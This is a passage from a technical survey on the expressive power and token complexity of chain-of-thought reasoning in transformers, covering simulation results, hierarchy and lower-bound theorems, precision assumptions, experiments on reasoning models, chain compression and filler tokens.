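where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. The left-hand inclusion is the simulation above. The right-hand one goes in the other direction, with a Turing machine simulating the transformer. The machine stores the key and value of every position on its tapes. For each new token, it goes through the whole list, computes each score and adds the weighted value to a running total. That makes at most (n + t)² operations for each attention mechanism, and each takes little time because the numbers have only logarithmically many bits.

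The t² bound therefore comes from simulating attention by checking every pair of positions. It does not show that t written steps can simulate t² machine steps. A chain of n tokens can solve every problem that takes linear time, but none that takes much more than quadratic time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran leave open whether a Turing machine could simulate a chain in nearly linear time.

Memory also limits what a chain can compute. A machine can simulate the chain by storing just the tokens written so far and recomputing everything else for each new token, reusing the same space. Recomputing a single pass takes logarithmic memory, so a chain of t steps needs only O(t + log n) memory. Recomputing is much slower than storing the keys and values, but it shows that a chain of linear length cannot solve a problem that needs more than linear memory.

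### One gate per token

Li and colleagues compared chains of thought with circuits instead of Turing machines. They proved that a transformer can use T steps to solve any problem that has circuits with T AND, OR and NOT gates. The transformer has constant depth and a constant number of bits per number, and its vectors have O(log n) entries.

The position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position, describe the circuit by listing at every position the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. For example, suppose the circuit computes x₂ AND (NOT x₁) and the input is 0 1. The encoding at position 2 specifies a NOT gate that takes its input from position 1. Attention fetches the 0, the feed-forward part turns it into a 1, and the model writes 1 at position 3. The encoding at position 3 specifies an AND gate with inputs from positions 2 and 3. Both contain 1, so the model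 writes 1, which is the answer.

The model writes one token per gate and feeds each result back into its first layer before the next gate uses it. A circuit a million gates deep therefore needs a long chain but no extra layers. The fixed part of the model does get bigger, however, because the position encodings have to describe every gate.

With chains of any polynomial length, this construction gives the class P/poly, which contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve. P/poly is larger than P because the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the problem is to decide, given an input of length n, whether program n ever stops. No algorithm can do this for every n. But the answer depends only on n, so for each length there is a trivial circuit that always outputs the right bit.

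Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for every input length, so its position encodings can contain that bit. In that case, the chain of thought doesn't compute the answer, because the encodings already contain it. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths, which is closer to the usual idea of an algorithm and is why they get the class P.

Li and colleagues also show that if the model's vectors can grow polynomially with n and its numbers have logarithmically many bits, T steps are as powerful as a circuit of about T + 1 gates, where each gate can be an entire TC0 circuit. Without a chain, the model has the power of one such gate, which is TC0 itself, and each token adds another. A token can therefore add much more computing power than an AND gate, because the model can attend to the whole input and chain before writing it.

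Their experiments agree with the theory in the cases tested. They trained small transformers from scratch on addition modulo 7, permutations from S5, repeated squaring modulo a prime, and evaluating circuits. Some models wrote a chain of intermediate results, while others received the same results as training targets but had to answer immediately. The chain improved accuracy most in models with few layers. On S5, most models without the chain were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers. With the chain, one layer was enough for repeated squaring. The researchers trained a new model for each input length, so they did not test whether a model could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

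### Do more steps always solve more problems?

The bounds above do not rule out that O(n) steps could solve everything O(n²) steps can. Thanh Le, A. Pavan and N. V. Vinodchandran ruled this out in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. They proved that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for every ε > 0 and every r(n) that is at least n and grows regularly enough, as all the usual polynomials do. For example, some problem is solvable with O(n^1.01) steps but not with O(n).

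For Turing machines, theorists normally prove such results by diagonalization. They construct a machine that takes another machine's description, runs that machine on its own description for the allowed time, and gives the opposite answer. The new machine disagrees at least once with every machine that stays within the time limit, so it solves a problem that none of them can. This construction requires a universal machine, one that can run any other from its description. Le and colleagues argue that transformers have no natural equivalent, since it is unclear what it would mean for one transformer to read another's layers and weights and carry out its computation. A transformer could instead simulate a Turing machine that simulates the other transformer, but this would reintroduce the quadratic overhead.

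Combining the known simulations gives only a rough hierarchy:

CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹).

The middle step is the classical time hierarchy theorem for Turing machines. The exponents are larger than necessary, and any power of r above 2 would work in place of r⁹. But this argument cannot separate n steps from n² steps.

Le and colleagues close the gap by padding, making the input longer without changing the problem. They assume, for contradiction, that O(n) and O(n^1.5) steps solve the same problems, and then consider any problem solvable with O(n²) steps.

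1. Add about m^(4/3) stars to each input of length m. An input of 1,000 symbols gets 10,000 stars.
2. Solving the original problem still takes on the order of m² steps. In terms of the new length N, which is roughly m^(4/3), that is only N^1.5.
3. By the assumption, some transformer then solves the padded problem with O(N) steps.
4. Another transformer can take the original input, write the stars itself and continue as the transformer in step 3 would. This costs O(m^(4/3)) tokens in total, which is less than m^1.5.

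So any problem solvable in O(n²) steps would also be solvable in O(n^1.5) steps and therefore, by the assumption, in O(n) steps. Repeating the argument with n² in place of n^1.5 implies that O(n) and O(n³) steps solve the same problems, which contradicts the rough hierarchy. The argument also works for a smaller starting exponent but takes more rounds, because each round doubles the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1.

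A Turing machine can easily skip the stars, but in a transformer they would affect every average that attention computes, so the construction has to block attention to them. It also copies the vector at the last real input symbol to the last star, so that the chain begins with the right token. The transformer in step 4 must instead produce stars for exactly the right number of steps and then switch to solving the problem.

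The theorem guarantees that a harder problem exists but does not identify a familiar one, so it does not show how many tokens parity or reachability needs. It also does not cover chains shorter than the input, because padding can only make inputs longer. It is also unknown whether increasing the number of steps by a logarithmic factor is enough to solve any new problem.

The position encodings may include numbers that depend on the input's length, such as m^(4/3) rounded down. This is harmless when the numbers are easy to compute. If arbitrary numbers were allowed, the encodings could again contain answers that no algorithm can find, and the upper bound that the proof uses would fail.

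### Precision and idealised attention

The transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation differs from deployed models. Its positions cannot attend to themselves, and its layers can choose which part of a vector to normalise. More importantly, it uses hard attention, and its numerical precision grows with the length of the input and chain.

The last two assumptions matter because the vectors for neighbouring cells soon become almost identical. For large h, φ(h)·φ(h + 1) is about 1 − 1/(2h⁴), so at cell 1,000 the right cell outscores its neighbour by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Hard attention still picks the right cell if the numbers have enough digits, but the common 32-bit format cannot distinguish the two scores beyond roughly the sixtieth cell. Softmax would give the two cells nearly equal weight and mix their symbols. Multiplying the scores by a large factor makes softmax more selective,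 but the factor has to grow polynomially with the length of the chain.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, simulate a counter machine, which has no tape, so the model never has to look up cells. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers and can only add to them, subtract from them and compare them with zero, but it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each token in the chain records the rule the machine has just applied. The model recovers a counter's value by counting how often each rule appears in the chain, and softmax attention can do this because counting requires only averages.

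The example is again parity. The machine sets a counter to the number of ones and subtracts 2 while the counter is positive. It accepts if the counter reaches zero. On 1110 the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the machine rejects after two tokens. On 1111 the counter goes from 4 to 2 to 0, and the machine accepts.

Counting discards the order of the symbols, which doesn't matter for parity. But Jiang and colleagues prove that their counting programs cannot recognise palindromes, even with an unlimited chain. To handle general inputs, they add a relative position encoding, which adjusts the attention score according to the two positions involved. The model then writes dummy tokens until the current length, in binary, encodes the positions where a given letter occurs in the input. It repeats this for each letter of the alphabet and uses the resulting lengths as the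 counters' starting values.

This proves Turing completeness, meaning that a suitable transformer can perform any computation if its chain can be as long as needed. The construction is far too slow to use. An input of 20 symbols requires a length with at least 22 binary digits, or more than two million tokens, before the actual computation begins. The number of tokens can be exponential in the number of Turing machine steps, so the theorem does not show that softmax transformers can solve every problem in P with chains of polynomial length. The transformers in the proof also multiply attention scores by log n, unlike the standard design.

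Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, return to O(t) tokens with softmax, but let the model grow. Almost every number inside their transformer is −1, 0 or 1, and it stores positions in binary. It finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, using one layer per binary digit. The chain also records the head's position in binary at regular intervals, so the model never has to add up a long list of moves. Attention scores for right and wrong matches stay well apart, and extra feed-forward layers round small errors back to −1, 0 or 1. A common 16-bit format is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

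The number of layers and the size of the vectors must grow as log t. Doubling the longest chain the model must handle therefore adds only a constant number of layers, but no single transformer works for all lengths. With this many layers, a model can recognise any regular language up to the chosen length without writing a chain, so in this setting the chain matters for harder problems.

Another approach keeps both the model and its precision fixed. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) treats the chain as a queue, with symbols added at the back and removed from the front. Attention reaches exactly s tokens back, where s is the number of cells the Turing machine uses, so the oldest token within reach is the front of the queue and the next token written is the back. Because the model always attends the same distance back, it never needs to calculate a head position. But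 simulating one Turing machine step takes on the order of s tokens, because every symbol in the queue has to move from the front to the back.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens needed per machine step by using many queues of increasing size, with the symbols near the tape head in the smallest ones. Simulating one step of a machine with k tapes takes O(s^(6k/K)) tokens, where K is the transformer's number of layers times the number of attention mechanisms per layer. With k = 2 and K = 6,000, s^(6k/K) is at most 2 for every s up to 2⁵⁰⁰. The proof still uses hard attention, although each position needs to attend to only a few others at fixed distances.

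The constructions compare as follows, where t is the number of Turing machine steps:

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Size of the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | O(log t) | Fixed | O(t) |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | O(log t) | Fixed | O(t) |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Constant | Position encodings grow with t | O(t log t) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | O(t) | Fixed | Exponential in t |
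| Li and Wang | Hard | Constant | Fixed for each c | O(t·sᶜ) for any c > 0 |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | O(log log t) | Layers and vectors grow as log t | O(t) |

Kolaitis and Sengupta list Jiang and colleagues' result under logarithmic precision. This is consistent with the table, because the logarithm of an exponentially long chain's length is proportional to t.

No construction here combines softmax, constant precision, a model of fixed size and a chain of O(t) tokens. To test which of these resources matters in trained models, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. Six-layer models did well when trained on short chains, but when trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens, they were already inaccurate at lengths well below that. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference,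 but adding two layers fixed the problem. So low precision does not seem to have caused the failure, although the constructions with a fixed number of layers need more precision as chains grow. This is a single task, and the deeper models may simply have been easier to train.

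## How many reasoning tokens does a given task need?

A task's token complexity is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that suffices for every input of size n. A Turing machine simulation proves that a chain of a certain length is long enough, but a much shorter one might also work. The hierarchy theorem proves that some tasks need longer chains than others, but it does not identify those tasks. Finding a task's token complexity therefore also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every shorter chain fails on at least one input.

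Lower bounds on running time can give lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens. An ordinary computer can run a transformer, so a short chain for a task would give a fast algorithm for it. If a single pass takes about n² operations on an input of length n, and every algorithm for the task takes at least t(n), the chain must have at least t(n)/n² tokens. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, point out that this rarely helps, because few specific problems have useful proven lower bounds on running time. Even a bound well above linear could be too weak. If every algorithm for some task needed n^1.5 operations, dividing by n² would give a bound of less than one token.

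It is also hard to prove that a task needs a very long chain. Any machine that solves a task in t steps gives a chain of O(t) tokens that solves it, so a proof that some task needs n² tokens would also prove that it needs about n² machine steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, note that lower bounds like this on machine steps have been extremely hard to prove even for NP-complete problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result that transformers whose hard attention averages over ties can compute every linear-time function with O(n) tokens, so for these transformers at least, no linear-time task needs more than O(n) tokens.

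The unconditional lower bounds for specific tasks are therefore roughly linear. They come from two simplified models of a transformer that restrict it differently.

### Hard attention and fixed bits

Amiri and colleagues assume unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one position. The number of layers L and the number of heads per layer H must stay constant, but the vectors may grow, and the model may differ between input lengths.

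Under these rules, a head reads one position at a time, but which position it reads can depend on the whole input. A single head can therefore check in one pass whether a string consists entirely of ones, by attending to a 0 if there is one. The answer depends on every bit, as parity does, so dependence on every bit is not enough to show that parity needs a linear chain.

The proof fixes some of the input bits in advance and leaves the others free.

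1. For large n, one can fix at most a tenth of the bits in such a way that every vector the model computes over the input depends on at most c free bits, where c does not grow with n. This works because a head ranks every combination of position and content. Once a fixed bit supplies a combination near the top of the ranking, the head never reads anything further down. Hahn proved an earlier version of this lemma in 2020 by choosing the fixed bits at random.
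2. The first token of the chain depends on the vectors at the last input position, one for each layer. Fixing the free bits behind them, at most c per layer, fixes the token.
3. For each later token, go through the layers and heads in order. For each head, find the position that could get the highest attention score under any setting of the free bits. If it is in the chain, its content can no longer change. If it is in the input, fix the bits that give it this score, again at most c of them. The head now has to read that position. This uses up at most c·H·L free bits per token.

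A chain of T tokens, including the answer, thus uses up at most c·H·L·T free bits. If this is less than 0.9n, some bits are still free although the answer can no longer change. That is impossible for parity, where flipping any bit changes the answer. Hence

T ≥ 0.9n / (c·H·L),

which is Ω(n). The obvious chain, which writes the parity of the bits so far after each bit, has n tokens and is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

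That constant factor is enormous. For binary inputs, each layer replaces c with c·(2ᶜkH + 1), where k is a whole number that depends on how many bits must stay free. Even with k = H = 1, c is 3 after one layer, 27 after two and about 3.6 billion after three. For a three-layer model, the bound therefore exceeds one token only when the input has over ten billion bits. A sharper proof might give a stronger bound, but the current theorem describes how chains must grow and rules out very little at practical lengths.

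### Multiplication, medians, graphs and regular languages

The same argument works for any task whose answer stays open after someone fixes a small fraction of the input.

- Multiplication: for two n-bit numbers, the middle digit of the product alone needs Ω(n) tokens. Apart from carries, it is the parity of about n products of single bits. The schoolbook method writes on the order of n² tokens, but Amiri and colleagues construct a chain of O(n log n) tokens from a fast multiplication algorithm based on the Fourier transform.
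- Median: finding the middle one of n numbers needs Ω(n) tokens. Listing the smaller half in order is enough.
- Reachability: a graph with v nodes and m edges needs Ω(m log v) tokens, which is linear in the input because each edge takes about 2·log₂ v bits to write down. A breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards from the starting node, achieves this bound.

The reachability bound comes from drawing parity as a graph. The graph is a row of columns, each with two nodes, "even" and "odd". Each 0 in the string adds two arrows straight across to the next column, and each 1 adds two arrows that cross over. A path leads from the first "even" node to the last one exactly when the string has an even number of ones. A shallow circuit can solve reachability on these graphs, so the bound holds whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

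A transformer with unique hard attention recognises any regular language in AC0 without a chain of thought, but needs a chain of length Ω(n) for every other regular language. No regular language requires an intermediate number of tokens, such as √n. For example, detecting two ones in a row takes no reasoning tokens, while parity takes a linear number. This gap exists because for every regular language outside AC0, there are two blocks of equal length, u and v, such that whether a string built from these blocks is in the language depends on how often u occurs modulo some number.

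The dichotomy also covers A5 shuffles, since a finite automaton can track them. With hard attention, the chain of thought for this task must grow linearly with input length, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

### Evidence from training

The bound does not apply to transformers with softmax attention at log precision, which can compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues argue that the linear bound is still a good guide to practice, because training does not find such transformers for long inputs. Their argument relies on average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over random inputs. For parity it is n. Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when sensitivity grows linearly, a transformer can represent the function only with weights so finely tuned that a small change greatly increases the error. All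 four tasks are highly sensitive, including the middle digits of a product and the last digit of a median. Unlike the theorem, Amiri and colleagues' argument concerns what transformers can learn rather than what they can express, and they leave open whether some other kind of transformer could learn a sublinear chain for any of the four tasks.

They also trained small softmax transformers. For parity on strings of up to 500 bits, two-layer models learned to write either all the running parities or only every k-th one. The models succeeded at all lengths when k was at most about 3. For the median of up to 99 three-digit numbers, writing the complete list always worked, but omitting half or more of the entries sometimes led to failure.

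Keeping every k-th step gives a chain of n/k tokens, which is still linear in n. The theorem therefore does not rule out success at k = 10, and the failures probably come from training, as in the similar experiment on A5 by He and colleagues.

With the complete O(n log n) chain, the models multiplied binary numbers of 8 to 16 digits with at least 99.8% accuracy. Without a chain, they could not multiply numbers they had not seen in training, and they made most of their errors in the sensitive middle digits. On random graphs without cycles, models with a complete chain were almost always right, while models without one did no better than guessing. The exception was graphs of five nodes, where both reached about 90% accuracy.

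Amiri and colleagues also gave parity, multiplication and median problems to two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. When the models answered correctly, the length of their reasoning grew at least linearly with input length on all three tasks. DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit to compute parity and multiplied by the quadratic schoolbook method. These results are consistent with the theory but support it only weakly, because a model may write more tokens than it needs.

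### Limited bandwidth

Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different limit: how much information can pass from one part of the text to another while the model produces a token. They use the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which the same four researchers introduced in 2025. Cut an input x₁…xₙ after any position k, into a prefix and a suffix. A BAPO must find the answer from

- a summary of the prefix, f(x₁…xₖ), which has a bits and cannot depend on the suffix,
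- at most b tokens from the prefix, together with their positions, which are those with the highest scores under an attention function g that can use the suffix,
- the suffix itself and the number k.

A function h turns these into the answer. The same f, g and h must work for every cut and every way of choosing among tokens with equal scores. The summary represents what earlier positions in a decoder can compute before later tokens arrive, and the b tokens represent what later positions can look up. A problem is BAPO-easy if a and b can stay constant as n grows, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

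Parity is BAPO-easy with a = 1 and b = 0, since the parity of the prefix is a single bit. Majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, is BAPO-hard because the answer can depend on the exact number of ones in the prefix, which takes about log₂ n bits to transmit.

A constant-bandwidth BAPO with a chain of thought produces each token from the input and the chain so far. Tomlinson and colleagues show that majority then needs Ω(n) tokens by constructing two inputs that have different answers but lead to identical chains. They keep the cut at the same place in the input throughout, so the whole chain is on the suffix side.

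Most of the prefix consists of masking tokens, an equal number of zeros and ones that all the inputs share. The construction chooses them to include the zeros and ones with the highest attention scores for every possible summary, every suffix under consideration and every step of the chain. The b tokens that attention retrieves are therefore always masking tokens, which carry no information about the rest of the prefix.

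Now suppose a = 1. The summary has two possible values, so by the pigeonhole principle, two of any three prefixes must have the same summary. Let the three prefixes contain, besides the masking tokens, the bits 111, 011 and 001, and suppose the first two have the same summary. With the suffix 001, the first input has four ones among its six unmasked bits and the second has three, so only the first has a majority of ones. The summary, the retrieved tokens and the suffix are the same for both inputs, so the first chain token is the same, then the second, and so on up to the answer. Both inputs therefore get the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them. The same argument works for the other pairs with a suitable suffix.

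The construction needs room for masking tokens at every step, so it fails once the chain is long enough. For a summary of a bits and b retrieved tokens, the theorem rules out chains shorter than roughly n/(4^(a+1)·b). With an 8-bit summary and eight retrieved tokens, this bound exceeds one token only when n is above about two million. The constant is again far too small for the theorem to predict a chain's actual length.

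Similar proofs cover triplet matching and reachability. In triplet matching, the input is a list of numbers modulo m, and the question is whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to zero. Tomlinson and colleagues also include pointer chasing, in which each of n cells contains the number of another cell, and the task is to start at cell 1 and follow κ pointers.

| Problem | Tokens needed | Tokens that suffice | What the chain contains |
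|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, n bits | Ω(n) | O(n log n) | A running count in binary |
| Triplet matching, n numbers | Ω(n) | O(n) | For each number, the partner it would need and whether the list has it |
| Reachability, v nodes and m edges | Ω(m) | O(v²) | The nodes still to visit, rewritten after each visit |
| Pointer chasing, κ pointers | At least one, if κ grows more slowly than n | κ | Each cell reached |

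The logarithmic factor for majority disappears if a single token can hold the whole count, as it usually can in practice. For reachability, the bounds match on dense graphs, where m is close to v². It is unknown whether O(m + v) tokens are enough on sparse graphs.

Pointer chasing needs a chain of thought, but the chain can grow more slowly than the input. Following 20 pointers through a list of a million cells takes 20 tokens, because the chain only has to record the cells on the path.

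### The input-doubling loophole

The upper bounds in the table need an additional rule, because otherwise n + 1 tokens would be enough for any yes-or-no problem, even one that no algorithm can solve. The model could write a second copy of the input, so that at least one side of any cut contains a complete copy. Since f and h may be any functions, that side could give the answer immediately, and one bit would be enough to carry it across the cut.

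Tomlinson and colleagues close the loophole by requiring the summary to be self-consistent. A BAPO with the same a and b must be able to compute the summary of any prefix from the summary of a shorter prefix, a few retrieved tokens and the remaining text. This resembles a real transformer, in which earlier positions have the same limitations as later ones. The lower bounds still hold because the rule only makes the model weaker. The constructions in the table satisfy the rule because they use no summary.

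### Why the two models disagree about parity

Parity needs a chain of linear length with unique hard attention but no chain with a BAPO, because the two models limit different things. With unique hard attention, each head copies from only one position, so a fixed number of layers cannot add up n bits. The BAPO model limits how much information passes from the prefix to the suffix, but not the computation that produces it. The prefix function f can therefore compute the parity of a million bits and pass it on as a single bit.

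Every regular language is BAPO-easy because the summary can be the automaton's current state. For A5 shuffles, that state is one of 60 orders, which fits in six bits. A BAPO can therefore solve this task without a chain of thought, even though the task best illustrates the limits of a single pass.

A transformer with log precision and attention that can average gives yet another set of answers:

| Task | Unique hard attention | Constant-bandwidth BAPO | Averaging with log precision |
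|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Ω(n) | No chain | No chain |
| A5 shuffles | Ω(n) | No chain | O(log n) is not enough if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Majority | Ω(n) | Ω(n) | No chain |
| Reachability | Linear in the input | Linear in the input | O(log n) is not enough if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The entry for majority under hard attention follows from the fixed-bits argument, because fixing a tenth of the bits does not determine the majority. One head that averages can compute the proportion of ones, and log precision is enough to tell whether it exceeds one half. So a linear bound in both simplified models need not hold for every transformer.

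Neither result therefore applies to a deployed model such as GPT or Claude without a further argument that the model has the limitation the result assumes. Sensitivity provides such an argument for parity, where the hard-attention bound matches what happens in training and the BAPO prediction that the task is easy does not. The BAPO bounds assume that a model's usable bandwidth stays about the same as its input grows. The fixed-size number formats of real hardware make this plausible, but only experiments can show it.

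### Tests on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tomlinson and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025 on majority, triplet matching and reachability, using sizes n = 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101. For reachability, n is the number of nodes, and each graph had at most 3n edges. Each size had 250 instances with the answer yes and 250 with the answer no. In the majority instances, the winning side led by a single bit.

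GPT-5.2's accuracy fell quickly to chance as n grew with reasoning off, but was almost perfect on all three tasks at every effort setting with reasoning on. The number of reasoning tokens it used increased roughly linearly with n. Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more, about 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at n = 101 for majority and triplet matching, or more than 80 per item. Its accuracy on majority still fell to about 0.75.

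The researchers also tested three BAPO-easy tasks. The models needed far fewer tokens on these, and the number often stopped growing as inputs got longer. On two of them, finding the largest number and checking whether two strings are equal, the models were nearly perfect even without reasoning. The difference in token use is stronger evidence than the linear growth alone, because a model that just wrote more for longer inputs would have done so on the easy tasks too.

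To test the effect of too short a chain, the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve the problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. For triplet matching and reachability, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and performance fell as n increased. With 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect even at n = 101. This length is close to what the triplet-matching procedure in the table would need, which is about two tokens per number, or about 200 tokens at this size. The model's internal reasoning used more tokens, so it was longer than necessary.

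This test gave no usable result for Majority because GPT-5.2 often declined to count step by step or immediately gave a wrong total. It solved the same problems with internal reasoning. A model may therefore fail to follow a short procedure even when the prompt describes it.

These experiments cannot confirm the lower bounds. At n = 101, the theorem allows single-token chains for all but the smallest bandwidths, and the range of n, from 5 to 101, is too narrow to distinguish linear growth from n log n growth. The experiments do show that, on the tasks the theory classifies as hard, these two models needed more reasoning tokens as the input grew.

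### How far can a chain be compressed?

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) proposes an empirical version of the idea that each problem has a minimum chain length, called the token complexity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, for each question i and model π there is a threshold τ such that the model answers correctly exactly when its chain has at least τ tokens, regardless of the chain's style.

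One study tested five models on three sets of 500 mathematics problems each, using 31 prompts such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" and "use at most k words". On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts. Across all models and problem sets, the best length threshold for each question correctly classified 90 to 97% of the answers as right or wrong.

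This figure somewhat overstates how well the hypothesis holds. Lee and colleagues chose each threshold using the same 31 answers they then classified, and any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits perfectly. Still, the style of the chain had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. On one problem set, GPT-4o scored 81% with an average of 586 tokens when told to think step by step, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. Without a chain, it scored 42%.

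The thresholds suggest that much shorter chains are possible. Asking for concise answers made the chains 1.2 to 1.5 times shorter. If a model wrote exactly as many tokens as each question required, its chains would be 2.6 to 11 times shorter at the highest accuracy it could reach. But this requires knowing each threshold in advance, and prompting the model to estimate how many tokens it needed did not help. The model came close to the optimum when it first answered without a chain and wrote one only if a perfect checker rejected the answer.

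Lee and colleagues measure a threshold specific to each question and model. On grade-school problems, it averaged 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The theorems instead bound how the chain grows with n for the best possible transformer of a given kind. A fixed set of questions has no n, so it can show only by what factor chains shrink. In *ExpThink* (2026), for instance, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81 while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Much of the reduction came from removing hesitation and backtracking, and chains shrank less on harder problems.

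When a task needs a chain of linear length, shortening it by a constant factor lets a model handle larger inputs, but any fixed token limit will still be too small for some n. For example, if training reduces a model's chain from 5n tokens to 2n, a limit of 2,000 tokens allows inputs of size up to 1,000 instead of 400. On pointer chasing, by contrast, a model that copies out the whole list could shorten its chain by a factor that grows with n.

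Training difficulties may prevent a model from shortening its chain of thought long before any limit of the architecture does. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) proves that, for parity, the training signal for learning to skip intermediate steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps skipped. Gradual training can sometimes get around this at a fixed input size, as in the University of Chicago's multiplication experiment. That does not contradict the linear bound, which concerns what happens as the numbers get longer.

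### What a linear chain costs

Software that runs a transformer normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each new token requires only its own comparisons. After an input of n tokens, the t-th token of the chain attends to about n + t positions. A chain of T tokens therefore adds

(n + 1) + (n + 2) + … + (n + T) = nT + T(T + 1)/2

comparisons per head. If T is at least cn for some constant c > 0, the first term alone is at least cn², so a linear chain always has at least quadratic attention cost.

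However, reading the input already takes about n²/2 comparisons. If the chain has T = cn tokens, the total is about (1 + c)²·n²/2, so the chain multiplies the number of comparisons by (1 + c)², but the total still grows quadratically in n. Amiri and colleagues make the same point about asymptotic growth. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of 2,000 raises the total ninefold, from about 0.5 million comparisons to 4.5 million. A chain ten times as long as the input multiplies the total by 121. Running time increases by even more, because the model cannot write the chain's tokens in parallel.

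A short chain adds very little computation to that of reading the input. Following 1,000 pointers through a list of a million cells adds about 10⁹ comparisons to the 5 × 10¹¹ needed to read the list, an increase of 0.2%.

Dense graphs are at the other extreme. A graph with 1,000 nodes can have almost a million edges. If the model reads one token per edge and writes one token per edge, each attention head makes about 2 × 10¹² comparisons. An ordinary search program looks at each edge about once, which takes around a million steps. Amiri et al. and Tomlinson et al. therefore suggest letting models call external tools for such tasks or changing the architecture.

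## Can filler tokens or hidden steps replace written reasoning?

A chain of thought is slow because the model must write its tokens one at a time. A model can process a thousand filler tokens in a single pass. With loops or latent thought, the model still computes in sequential steps but doesn't write them out.

Filler tokens add width, the number of positions at which the network computes at the same time, while loops add depth, the number of operations it performs in sequence. A chain of thought also adds depth, but each step returns only one token to the first layer, while a loop returns the vectors at every position. For the cups, the network lacks depth, which filler tokens do not add.

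It makes no difference whether the model writes a fixed number of dots itself or receives them in the input. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. In a decoder, the vectors are the same in both cases.

### What filler can add

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use filler tokens. Their main task, 3SUM, asks whether a list contains three entries that add up to zero. Each entry is a short row of digits, added digit by digit modulo 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries qualify because their first digits add up to 10, which is 0 modulo 10, and so do their second digits.

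The work splits easily into independent parts. One layer can add a different pair of entries at each dot, and the next layer can check whether a third entry in the list cancels the sum. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether any dot had a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 entries with three digits each, the models reached 100% accuracy with filler dots and 66% without them, which was close to guessing. The models without dots had trained for five times as many rounds. But the models learned to use the dots only because half of their training examples had a written chain that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. On lists of 14 entries, models trained on dots alone reached about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Training on written chains in which later steps depended on earlier results did not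 teach the models to use the dots either.

The experiment does not show that a model of this size needs the dots. Pfau and colleagues mention a rough estimate from earlier work that 10 million parameters could be enough for lists of up to 10,000 entries. They consider that estimate unrealistic because of the limits of training, which may also explain the 66%.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that constant-depth transformers can compute all of AC0 with polynomially many filler tokens, but only part of it without filler. The proof assumes a constant number of bits per number and vectors with O(log n) entries.

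Transformers of this kind lack the space to compute every AC0 function without filler. Circuits of size O(nᵏ), for one fixed k, can simulate all such transformers, but some AC0 functions need larger circuits. Filler adds the space by providing one token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers can then simulate one circuit layer by first copying values along the wires and then combining them at the gates.

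This proof allows a different transformer for each input length. If a single efficient procedure must generate the transformers for all lengths, London and Kanade prove a strict gain only for transformers with a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many filler tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that transformers with log precision and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The transformers keep the same weights at every input length and use hard attention that averages over ties. The proof relies on writing each TC0 problem as a logical formula with a fixed number k of variables, each standing for a position in the input, which is possible if the circuits for different lengths follow a simple common rule. The formula for 3SUM, for example, is true if the entries at some three positions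 add up to zero. For an input of length n, the transformer gets nᵏ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula for all assignments at once. For 12 entries and three variables, that makes 1,728 tokens.

The result also implies that no polynomial number of dots lets a log-precision transformer track A5 shuffles for every n unless TC0 equals NC1. This fits the experiment by He and colleagues, where replacing the chain of thought with dots reduced accuracy on A5 to chance.

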